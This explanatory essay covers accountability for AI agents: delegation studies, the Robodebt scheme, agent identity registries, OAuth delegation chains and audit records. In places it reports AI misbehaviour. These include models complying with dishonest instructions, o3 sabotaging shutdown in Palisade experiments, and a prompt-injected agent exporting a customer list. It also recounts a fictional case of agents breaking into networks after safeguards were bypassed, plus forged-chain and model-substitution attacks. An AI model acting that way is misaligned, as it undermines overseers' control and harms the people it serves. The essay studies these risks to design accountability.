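Participants who set a goal, unlike those who wrote rules, never had to spell out the lie. Petrova (2025), in *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, reports very similar results from a second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. Part of the drop may come from the scale, because an undecided person could pick a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating. But instructions at work can be just as vague, as when a manager tells her agent to keep costs down without asking anyone to buy weak couplings.

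In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a large language model or another person. Petrova reports that in the die-roll task, participants did not request significantly more cheating from the machine than from the person. This suggests that much of the moral distance comes from delegating, whether to a machine or a person. Earlier research on human delegates is consistent with this. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to choose delegates who would donate the least on their behalf.

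GPT-4 complied with 93% of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, compared with 42% for human delegates, who could earn a bonus by complying. In a later tax game, where participants earned income and declared it and the tax went to charity, the machine complied with 61% of such instructions and the humans with 26%. These results support the idea that a human buyer might refuse an order to keep quiet about the couplings, and that an agent would be more likely to obey.

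However, the bonuses were small, and the researchers acknowledge that their studies leave out long-term relationships and collusion. A manager who tells her agent to cheat risks her job, so she might be more restrained than a participant in a laboratory game. The studies tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the compliance rates may not hold for current agents. Even the older models complied with requests to cheat significantly less often when the user explicitly banned cheating in the particular task. The studies also measured what people did, not how responsible they felt.

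Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. The study that describes the donation experiment found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in its own game, where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The bad effects may depend on whether the task makes cheating tempting and lets people give instructions vague enough to hide it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not involve an AI agent, shows how responsibility can spread through a large institution. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated calculation to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The calculation divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with what they had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, they had to disprove the discrepancy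 or repay the alleged overpayment.

A woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and truthfully declare no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. The calculation would give her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $13,000. The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Matthias's gap cannot explain this, because the software did not learn and anyone who understood the calculation could have predicted the error.

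Some officials had doubts about the robodebt proposal from the beginning. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) describes an assistant director, Tenille Collins, who worried in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without anyone testing it with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt short of time. The Department of Social Services, which worked on the proposal with Human Services, had legal advice that income averaging might not be consistent with the law.

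Several bodies could have stopped the scheme, but officials kept crucial information from two of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes the findings of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The Cabinet committee that approved the measure in March 2015 saw a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The Royal Commission found that when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, officials falsely told the Ombudsman's office that they had adjusted the scheme to meet the legal concerns. That April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme was already facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016.

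The Royal Commission's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, attributes this to officials who rushed the scheme, took little interest in whether it was legal, and went to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. It also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. Responsibility therefore eroded through the structure of the institution and through deliberate evasion. Robodebt is good evidence that an institution can lose track of responsibility without any AI, but weaker evidence that this happens when nobody is hiding anything.

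Thompson's confidence that investigators can find responsible individuals holds up fairly well. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by misleading Social Services officials in 2015 and Serena Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015. Canberra Daily reports that the commission attributed his failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

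According to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in the Goulburn Post, the former minister Stuart Robert defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. The Commission rejected the idea that anything compels ministers to do this. Robert said he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme down.

The findings against Withnell and Wilson came eleven years after Cabinet approved the scheme, even though investigators could consult dated briefs, emails and thousands of other documents. The Ombudsman had the authority to ask questions at the time but did not get truthful answers. People on low incomes had to prove that the government's calculations were wrong. Elish writes mostly about operators, but welfare recipients were arguably Robodebt's crumple zone, since the scheme's own error was treated as their dishonesty.

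### Whether organisations answer anyway

Companies have always divided work among many people, and courts still hold them liable. Thompson notes that a court can fine an organisation whether or not philosophers consider it a moral agent. An essay in Philosophy News argues that a company deploying AI typically has decisive control over its goals, limits and monitoring, so even a very fragmented business need not create a responsibility gap. The injured machine operator could sue, and the companies could argue among themselves about who pays what.

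This objection is strong when it comes to compensation, and Robodebt supports it. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with victims the following year, well before any inquiry had worked out which officials were at fault. The law is less settled for AI agents, though. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a 2026 brief from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The brief discusses an agent that deleted a company's entire production database, and finds that no case law determines who is responsible for such harm.

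Paying compensation is also different from fixing the cause. Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to holding only them responsible, because individuals have to make the changes and need a reason to.

### Whether talk of autonomy is an excuse

A different objection is that calling software autonomous helps its owners avoid blame. Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among her barriers to accountability, because people who have found one explanation for an error tend to underestimate the part humans played. She compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that describing systems as intelligent makes it seem plausible to blame them. They also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because they think it puts responsibility on the technology instead of its developers, owners or operators.

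By that standard, Matthias's paper is part of the problem, since it attributes some errors to the machine rather than to its designer or operator. But he does not seem to want companies to escape responsibility. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

A company can also sell a system on its autonomy while having a person nearby to blame when it fails. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Elish recounts that Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's original safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Yet within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

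The objection is right about the language, but it doesn't show that the accountability problem is imaginary. If anything, it shows that responsibility sometimes spreads because people benefit from spreading it. The statement "the purchasing agent decided the coupling was equivalent" is true, but it gives the injured operator no one to question. It is also true that a software company sold an agent that accepted substitutes without checking the load rating, and that the conveyor company let the agent spend up to $5,000 an order. This second description gives her someone to question, but to write it she would need to know whose agents took part.

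## What it takes to identify an AI agent and its principal

Suppose the supplier's log names the buyer as "PartsBuyer 4.2". That identifier could refer to at least five things, and each would lead the injured operator's lawyer to a different line of inquiry.

| What the identifier refers to | In the couplings order | What the lawyer learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The language model inside the purchasing agent | Which company developed the model | Which of its many users was buying parts |
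| A product | The purchasing software | Which company sold it | Which customer was running it |
| An instance | The copy running that night | Which messages and actions belong together | Who owned the copy |
| A task | This one order | Which limits applied to the order | Who set them |
| An owner | The conveyor company | Whom to question or sue | Which of the company's agents placed the order |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attaches identifiers to instances. An instance is a model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own memory, tools and interaction history. Operating systems similarly number each running copy of a program. Two instances of one model may serve different people and behave differently, so it would make little sense to block or trust all of a model's instances together. The boundary between instances is partly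 a convention, since one chip can process requests for several at once.

Standards bodies have not settled how to identify an AI agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists as open questions whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should belong to hardware, software or an organisation. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) recounts a similar discussion among engineers who write internet protocols, who have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. Flanagan thinks the information a service needs about an agent depends on how the information will be used. A service deciding whether to accept an order may need to know only that the agent has authority, not who gave it, but working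 out who should pay for a mistake requires more information.

Many agents have no identifier of their own because people give them their passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes this as a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. If the purchasing manager had given her agent her password, the supplier's log would show that she had accepted the couplings herself, and she would be in the moral crumple zone before anyone had investigated. NIST wants each agent to have a unique identifier bound to the user or system operating it. An agent's credentials are digitally signed statements of who it acts for and what it may do, and NIST wants them to expire quickly if the agent is short-lived.

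### Copies, mergers and short lives

A person's name works as an identifier because the person has one body, which is in one place at a time and usually lasts for decades. None of this is true of an agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib illustrate the difficulty in *How to Count AIs* (2026) with a story set in 2030.

A homeowner accepts an offer from the Claude app to speed up a slow internet connection. The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service that runs on GPT-7, while cheap, open-source Qwen agents examine the router and nearby access points. Twenty minutes later, the household's Alexa announces that connectivity can improve by 60%, and the homeowner declines to look at the details. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The household has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, because one or more of the agents found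 vulnerable access points and entered the default passwords.

When asked to investigate, Claude reports that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the connections. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody says the agent that approved the connection was theirs.

It is unclear how many AI actors are in this story. The original Claude and its copies could be eighteen agents with separate tasks, or one agent with a single goal. The GPT-7 service could be an outside contractor or, if it worked closely enough with the Claudes, part of the same agent.

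When someone copies an agent, it is unclear which copy is the original. This is true whether they copy only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far as well. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adds the case in which one copy is then trained a little further. An agent's weights, instructions and memories can also be replaced one at a time until none of the originals remain. Agents can merge too, and if one purchasing agent may spend $5,000 and another $2,000, somebody has to decide how much the combined agent may spend.

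Finding an agent's owner is easier than these puzzles make it seem. If a copy of the purchasing agent accepted the couplings and stopped running eight seconds later, the lawyer needs a record of which agent started it and for whom. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want identity systems to track agents' ancestry and authorisations, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The owner can still answer for what the copy did, just as an employer can answer for the actions of an employee who has since died. It is much harder to say what it would mean to hold the copy itself to account.

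### Thin identity

Because of that difference, Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an action to a principal, and they compare it to the "Know Your Customer" rules that make banks establish who is behind an account. The link gives a court or regulator a place to start, but it does not prove that the principal did anything wrong.

Without a way to identify an agent and its principal, investigators could easily start in the wrong place. The agent in Arbel and colleagues' fictional scenario has Claude's name, but that doesn't show that Anthropic, Claude's developer, told it to break into networks. The culprit is a single person who got round GPT-7's safeguards and told it to take over home networks through "optimisation" services. GPT-7 started fifteen Qwen agents, which then laid a trap for an innocent Claude agent. When the FBI arrives at the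 door, its evidence makes the homeowner look more suspicious than the person who planned the scheme.

Thin identity would also let regulators enforce licensing for agents in fields such as medicine or finance, since they could trace an unlicensed agent to the company that deployed it.

Anyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does, so even a careful, law-abiding user may prefer that its actions be hard to trace. Businesses have long hidden behind layers of subsidiaries, and starting another copy of an agent is far cheaper than setting up another company. If Arbel and colleagues are right about these incentives, companies will not provide enough thin identity unless their customers or the law demands it.

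### Thick identity

Arbel and colleagues believe that thin identity is necessary but can deal with only a small share of the harm agents will cause, so the law also needs a way to tell the agents themselves apart. Their practical reasons are that the principal may be abroad, dead, insolvent or impossible to find. Their main reason is that even a principal who is easy to find and able to pay may have had no reasonable way to prevent the harm.

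Arbel and colleagues ask readers to imagine that a Wal-Mart employee commits a mass killing and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Sometimes the company should pay, for example if it could easily have screened the employee. But the employee knew about the attack in advance and could have chosen not to carry it out. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents are often in a position similar to the employee's. An agent's goals come from its training, its developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, so no human knows exactly what they are. Checking every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. They therefore want the law to act on agents directly, by taking away money or permissions that an agent needs to achieve its goals.

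To deter misbehavior, a penalty has to reach the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If each twin cares only that at least one of them prospers, Anna will be willing to confess to everything Betty does and give Betty her assets before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. By the same reasoning, whether several copies of Claude are one agent or many depends on whether they share goals, not on how many programs are running.

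Experiments by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues, provide a little evidence on how models treat their copies. In these experiments, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Some models may care less about a shutdown if copies of them will survive, as Arbel and colleagues conclude, or models trained on human writing may be reacting to dramatic wording. This evidence can't settle where one agent ends and another begins. Observing agents at work may not help much either, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

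Thick identity would have done little about the couplings. The purchasing agent left out the load rating by mistake, and the people who could correct that worked for the software company. Fining the agent would change nothing unless it somehow led to better software. The argument for thick identity is stronger for agents that run for months with their own money and little supervision, particularly if they pursue goals nobody gave them. Arbel and colleagues expect such cases to be common, but that is a forecast. They propose companies owned by humans and run by AIs as a way to supply both kinds of identity. For now, thin identity is easier to achieve, and most technical proposals address it.

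### Binding an agent to a person or company

Chan and colleagues call one such proposal identity binding. Someone first authenticates a person or company, for instance by checking a passport or an entry in a company register, and then links that identity to an agent instance or its actions. For example, an agent's internet phone call could have a tag identifying the person who controls the agent, which would help investigators pursue phone scams.

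An agent can be linked to more than one party. An employee may have started it, a manager may have reviewed its work, and an insurer may have agreed to cover it. These links need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the information and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers give subscribers' details to criminal investigators. Or anyone dealing with the agent might learn only that some real person is responsible for it.

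Parts of this already exist. Banks have to check who their customers are, so an agent that logs in to a bank account can be traced to the account holder. Many other services have only a username, though, and Chan and colleagues find no comparable system for agents that deal with each other directly, as the comparison agent and the sales agent did. An identity tag on an agent's output is also easy to lose. People can strip out data attached to a file and may be able to remove a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself. Linking every mouse click to a principal is probably infeasible, so designers would have to decide which actions, or groups of actions, to link.

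Chan and colleagues expect online platforms to drive adoption because fake accounts cost them money. For example, one man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. Customers may also prefer platforms where someone is accountable for each agent, as passengers prefer ride services that check their drivers' identities.

### Certification

The conveyor company may know who is behind the supplier's sales agent and still not know whether the agent is any good. Chan and colleagues propose that agents come with certificates, which might state which tools an agent can use, how capable it is, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after use. These claims could come from the agent's user, the company that deployed it or an outside auditor. Anyone relying on a certificate has to check that its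 claims are true and that they apply to this particular agent. Somebody also needs the power to revoke the certificate, because claims about an agent's behaviour may become outdated as it runs.

A certificate could have prevented the injury if the conveyor company had dealt only with sales agents that had passed a test of whether they called a part "equivalent" when its load rating was too low. An auditor could test for this with a few hundred sample requests. Someone would first have had to recognise the danger, but an auditor who specialised in machine parts might well have done so.

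Broader claims are harder to support. Chan and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet give meaningful general guarantees about how an AI system will behave, so certificates could create false confidence. Verifying other claims might require auditors to read an agent's logs, which customers may not want. Auditors may also be incompetent, or too close to the companies they audit. For example, TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, as one would expect if the certificate was easy to get and the worst sites had the most to gain from it.

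A certificate that is accurate when an auditor issues it can also become misleading later. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes an attacker who registers an agent properly, builds a good reputation, then secretly replaces its model. Recording a digital fingerprint of the original model is not enough if the attacker can get the new one approved by persuading or hacking the issuer. The proposed defence is to keep comparing the agent's behaviour with what its declared model should produce. This should catch a crude substitute, but perhaps not one that behaves normally until it has a chance to steal something valuable.

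### A registry of pseudonyms

The most concrete recent design for thin identity comes from a workshop in August 2026, hosted by Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators took part. As Hadfield and colleagues describe it, the system would work like this:

1. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal that the law can hold responsible.
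2. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little by itself, but other parties can send the registry a request to trace it.
3. The agent's profile goes into the registry too. It would normally include the models and evaluations behind the agent, the identity of the principal, what the agent may do and who authorised it, and optional details such as its purpose.
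4. Other parties decide how much to check. They can ignore identity altogether, confirm that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile.
5. Neutral third parties can hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent causes harm, they disclose some or all of it in response to due legal process.

In identity engineering, "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent, so two counterparties cannot match their records by comparing identifiers. The number plate analogy works well for tracing but poorly for pairwise identifiers, because everyone sees the same plate.

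Hadfield and colleagues want stricter identification requirements for more consequential actions. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and agents might likewise have to identify themselves before renting AI chips or ordering biological materials. The scheme would need no new law or government body, because companies could begin with existing and proposed standards.

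Suppose every company in the couplings order had registered its agents. The purchasing agent gives the comparison agent an identifier and asks for prices. A price request isn't binding, so the comparison agent confirms only that the identifier exists before starting the search. Before accepting the order, the supplier's sales agent looks up the purchasing agent's authorisation and finds that it may buy standard parts for up to $5,000, so the order goes through as before.

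After the injury, the operator's lawyer collects the identifiers from the companies' logs and obtains a court order, and the registry discloses four legal names. The lawyer now knows whom to question, including the comparison company, which could otherwise have remained an unnamed service between the buyer and the supplier.

She would not learn from the registry what the agents said to each other about the word "equivalent", because it holds only identities and permissions. Hadfield and colleagues do mention durable records of agents' activity among the existing standards the scheme could draw on. The registry could have prevented the purchase only if someone had written the load rating into the purchasing agent's authorisation and the sales agent had checked that authorisation. Passing a permission intact from one agent to the next is a separate technical problem.

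Making the checks optional is also a weakness. If the supplier's software ignored identity for small orders, its log might contain no identifier for the lawyer to trace. Companies would probably decide how much to check based on the price of the order, since that is what they stand to lose. But the harm a machine part causes has little to do with its price, and the person who needed the record was not involved in the sale.

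### What linked records reveal

An identifier that helps an injured worker can also help someone who wants to monitor the agent's user. Flanagan argues that agents' activity is more revealing than web browsing because it can show what a person wants, what constrains them and which decisions they are willing to delegate. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while their instructions to an agent might show that they need a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Even if no single company has all of this information, shared identifiers could let several companies combine what they have.

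Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, expose people to harassment and make them less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. They also warn that attackers could use leaked records to pick out valuable agents and learn which services they visit, or could steal an agent's ID. For accountability, a stolen ID would be worse than a missing one, because investigators would trace it to an innocent principal.

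The registry design addresses much of this objection. The airline and the hotel would see different pseudonyms, and neither would learn the traveller's name without a reason. But the profile may describe what the agent is trying to achieve, which is the sort of information Flanagan worries about. Pseudonyms also give limited protection if the messages are distinctive. Language models with web access have matched anonymised interview transcripts to named researchers.

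Privacy can also make abuse harder to detect. If one person registers a thousand agents under unrelated pseudonyms to post fake reviews, a shop cannot tell that they have the same owner. Only the registry could find this out, and only if it checked.

### Who keeps the register

A registry that can connect every pseudonym to its owner is an attractive target for hackers and governments. *Who Sent This Agent?*, adapted from a talk at the same workshop by the chief executive of the identity company SpruceID, warns against two designs. In the first, one platform would keep the complete record of who uses which agents for what, which would make attribution simple but give the platform a lot of power. In the second, every agent would show its owner's identity to every service it used, which would let each service track the owner.

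SpruceID prefers that agents carry credentials from several issuers and show only what each transaction requires. A bank might confirm that an agent can pay, and an employer that it may submit invoices. Regulated intermediaries would know which person was behind the agent and disclose that person's identity only under legal process. A government that both issued the credentials and ran the system that processed them could see every transaction, so SpruceID wants to separate these roles. The company sells digital identity systems to governments, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the technology is no longer unusual. By its count, the number of people eligible for digital credentials held in wallets, such as driving licences on phones, has grown from about 65 million in 2021 to more than 840 million, though this doesn't measure how many people use them.

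*Who is the 'I' in AI?* goes further and rejects central registration on technical grounds. It argues that a registrar suits people and companies that last, but not agents that someone can instantly copy or retire on platforms that do not trust one another. It proposes that agents use identifiers derived from their own cryptographic keys, without a registrar's permission. However, it also assumes that an attacker can create valid identifiers at almost no cost. Such an identifier shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but the injured operator has no one to sue until somebody connects that key to a person or company.

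Hadfield and colleagues recognise that storing identity data in centralised registries is risky, and their main answer is to have a neutral party hold sensitive data in escrow. This would stop the registry's staff, or a hacker who broke in, from seeing everything at once. It leaves open who appoints the neutral party and which courts it obeys. A promise to disclose identities only through legal process gives no protection where judges approve whatever the police ask for.

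### Registered owners who are not the real ones

A dishonest principal might register with no intention of answering for the agent. The registry requires a legal person, but a new company with no assets qualifies. Arbel and colleagues point out that many American states do not make limited liability companies disclose their owners. In Wyoming, the founding document has to give little more than the company's name and the details of someone who can receive legal papers for it. The operator's lawyer could correctly trace the agent to such a company and still not learn who owns it.

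SpruceID would follow the chain to a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, as financial regulation already requires of some institutions. The registry could adopt that rule. Hadfield and colleagues say the profile should identify the ultimate legal person an agent acts for, but they don't say how a registry would verify this, and verification is the expensive part. As described, the design does not answer the objection. It works best against companies like the conveyor company and its supplier, which have premises, customers and insurance and never intended to hide.

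### People who have to prove they are not agents

An agent with its owner's password can also avoid the system by posing as its owner. NIST says services used by the general public may struggle to tell the two apart. A shop that wanted to enforce registration would therefore have to test every visitor, including people who have never used an agent. CAPTCHA puzzles, such as picking out traffic lights, are unreliable, according to Chan and colleagues, and stricter tests could require people to reveal who they are.

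Chan and colleagues instead suggest giving owners less reason to pass their agents off as human. A website could open a separate channel for agents, with faster responses and higher request limits. That might work for a shop that welcomes agents, but it would not attract anyone using an agent to buy up concert tickets.

Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create this burden. Their optional checks would keep it out of most everyday transactions, and people opening a bank account have to identify themselves anyway. The problem would arise with services that currently ask for no identification but might start to once agents arrive in large numbers. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If such a service admitted only registered agents and people who could pass a test, a disabled person with an unregistered agent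 might be unable to use it.

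## Tracing authority through several agents

Services can log an agent's actions under the purchasing manager's name even if she never gave the agent her password. The agent may instead hold an access token, which is data that a service accepts in place of a password. If the token identifies only her, every service the agent uses will log her name. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, describes a hypothetical agent that follows instructions on a malicious web page to export a customer list. The company's monitoring system shows an employee with the right permissions running the export at two in the morning, and nothing in the log indicates that software did it while she was asleep.

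A borrowed token also lets the agent do everything its owner can, even if she wanted it to do only one small job, and the company cannot cut off the agent without cutting her off as well. The practice is still common. In the Gravitee survey that *AI Identity* cites, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. A shared key makes attribution even harder than a borrowed token does, because anyone with the key could have produced the log entry.

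### Tokens that name both parties

OAuth lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password, and has been in use for nearly two decades, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. In January 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published an extension called RFC 8693 for software that has to pass authority along. This extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the owner, so a service that receives it cannot tell the agent from the owner. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both.

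For the purchasing agent, delegation would work like this:

1. The manager signs in at her company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and receives a token that identifies her.
2. The purchasing agent sends the server two tokens, hers and its own.
3. The server checks that both are valid. Her token may include a "may_act" field naming a party that can act for her, and the server can refuse any other.
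4. The server issues a new token. The "sub" field, short for subject, names the manager, and the "act" field, short for actor, names the purchasing agent. Other fields set what the token permits, which service it is for and when it expires.

If the agent sends only the manager's token in step 2, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. A company can therefore comply fully with the standard and still have logs that attribute the agent's actions to the manager.

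When the purchasing agent hires the comparison agent, the comparison agent can exchange the token again. It then becomes the current actor, and the purchasing agent moves one level down:

```
sub: purchasing manager
act: comparison agent
     act: purchasing agent
```

The most recent actor comes first, and each further exchange nests the earlier ones deeper. In principle, a service at the end of a long chain could read the whole history from a single token.

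### What a service may rely on

The standard by Jones and colleagues restricts how the nested names can be used. A service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the supplier had banned the purchasing agent over unpaid invoices. If the comparison agent is now the current actor and the purchasing agent is listed one level down, a supplier that follows the standard must ignore the purchasing agent when deciding whether to grant access. The names don't prevent the order, but an investigator can still use them for attribution after an accident.

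It is less clear how far she should believe them. In June 2026, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues pointed out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating the path from one exchange to the next. One company's server might drop the earlier names that the previous company's server had kept.

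The names in a delegation chain can also be false. Darinor describes an attack, disclosed on an OAuth mailing list in February 2026, in which a compromised intermediary takes the manager's token from one job and an agent's token from an unrelated job and presents them together. Both tokens are valid, so the server signs a new one recording that the manager delegated to that agent, which she never did. A forged chain with a genuine signature can be worse than no chain. One proposed defence is for every delegation to produce a signed receipt that refers back to the manager's original consent, so that parts of two different chains could not be combined.

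The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the manager withdraws her authority, tokens further down the chain may keep working until they expire, unless someone has built a way to cancel them.

### Authority that can only shrink

The usual proposal for limiting what later agents may do is that authority can only shrink as it passes down a chain, since nobody should be able to hand on more than they hold. Engineers call this scope attenuation. If G₁ stands for what the principal allows, and G₂, G₃ and so on for what each later step allows, then the authority in force at step k is whatever all of them allow:

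A_k = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ G_k

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. Another grant can remove something from the overlap but can never add anything.

Take a larger company than the conveyor maker, with two agents in its purchasing department:

| Step | Limits at this step | Authority in force |
|---|---|---|
| The manager authorises the first agent | Approved suppliers, €50,000 a month | Approved suppliers, €50,000 a month |
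| The first agent authorises the second | €10,000 an order | Approved suppliers, €50,000 a month, €10,000 an order |
| The second agent states its own limit | €20,000 an order | No change |

The second agent tries to place a €12,000 order with an approved supplier. The order is within the month's budget and the limit the agent claims for itself, but it fails because the first agent allowed only €10,000. The second agent then orders €9,000 of parts that happen to be unsafe. This order passes if the supplier is on the approved list and the month's budget has €9,000 left. None of the grants mentioned safety, so their overlap does not exclude unsafe parts.

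The rule therefore preserves only the limits that people write into a grant of authority. If the purchasing agent's grant had included a minimum load rating, that limit would have bound every later agent, regardless of what that agent had read.

Budgets raise a further difficulty because delegation chains can branch. Suppose the first agent delegates to six others and gives each the same authority. Each can place a €9,000 order without breaking its limits, but together they spend €54,000. Checking each chain separately would not catch the combined spending. Someone has to keep a single running total, or the first agent has to divide the budget before handing it out.

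Companies also find the rule harder to enforce on each other than on themselves. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in August, explains that existing tokens usually carry a fixed set of permissions, and that often only the issuer's policy prevents a later step from exceeding an earlier one. A supplier that receives the €20,000 claim has no general way to see from the token that the true limit is €10,000. *AI Identity* adds that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. Software can easily compare two amounts of money, but it can't easily tell whether all of one company's "standard parts" count as another's "approved components". The couplings order went wrong over a similar term.

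### What a complete record holds

An investigator also needs to know what the agents did within their limits. A complete record of a single action would include:

- the requester, meaning the principal whose request led to the action
- the planner, the agent that decided on this step
- the executor, the agent that carried it out
- the tool it used and what it sent to that tool
- the authority in force at the time, and who had granted it
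- the checks that ran, their results, and what happened if one failed

The planner and the executor may be different agents. In the couplings order, the purchasing agent decided to buy and the payment agent paid. If the record named only the executor, the operator's lawyer would trace the order to the one agent that never dealt with the part.

Checks are the weakest part of most logs. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for enforcing rules while agents run. For every action, its records should let an auditor determine which rules applied, where the software evaluated them, what the outcome was and how the system responded. The software makes these checks before, during and after an action, and there is a separate route for decisions that need a person. When one agent divides a job among several others, the records form a tree, which is meant to keep responsibility from being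 diluted.

In a simulated purchasing task with 50 random variations, Besanson compared this design with four alternatives, including one that only audited actions afterwards. When the rules were exact, no action broke a hard limit. When Besanson added errors to the rules or made enforcement sometimes fail, violations increased with the error rate. The simulation tested the mechanism under controlled conditions, so its results cannot predict how a real purchasing department would fare. Besanson also warns that if a rule misses a class of harmful actions, audits will check actions against the wrong specification. An auditor would then find no violation in the record of the €9,000 order for unsafe parts.

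Much existing software falls well short of this list. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *AI Identity*, a tool call made through MCP has no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it, and each tool tends to keep its own log. An investigator might find the payment in one place and the permission in another, with nothing linking them.

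### The audit architecture drafted at the IETF

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT propose a way to connect such records. They give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To get a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

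Each participant would keep its own records, of four types:

- Interaction records hold instructions, approvals and conversations, including conversations between agents.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Action records describe what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as the supplier's ordering system.
- Authorisation transition records show how permissions changed over time, for instance when someone approved an exception or a permission expired.

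All the records from one job share an identifier, and each refers to the event that led to it. In the couplings case, an investigator could compare the manager's instructions with the purchasing agent's message to the comparison agent and see that the message left out the load rating. She could then read the exchange in which the sales agent offered an "equivalent". A nested token would not have revealed the omission or the exchange.

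The design assumes that an agent's account of itself may be wrong. A service records the request it received, whatever the agent reports having sent, and an independent party should store the records. Attestation and receipts are optional safeguards. Attestation is evidence about the system that produced a record, such as which software was running and how it was configured. A receipt proves that a record existed in a particular form when it was accepted by a transparency log, which issues the receipt and allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

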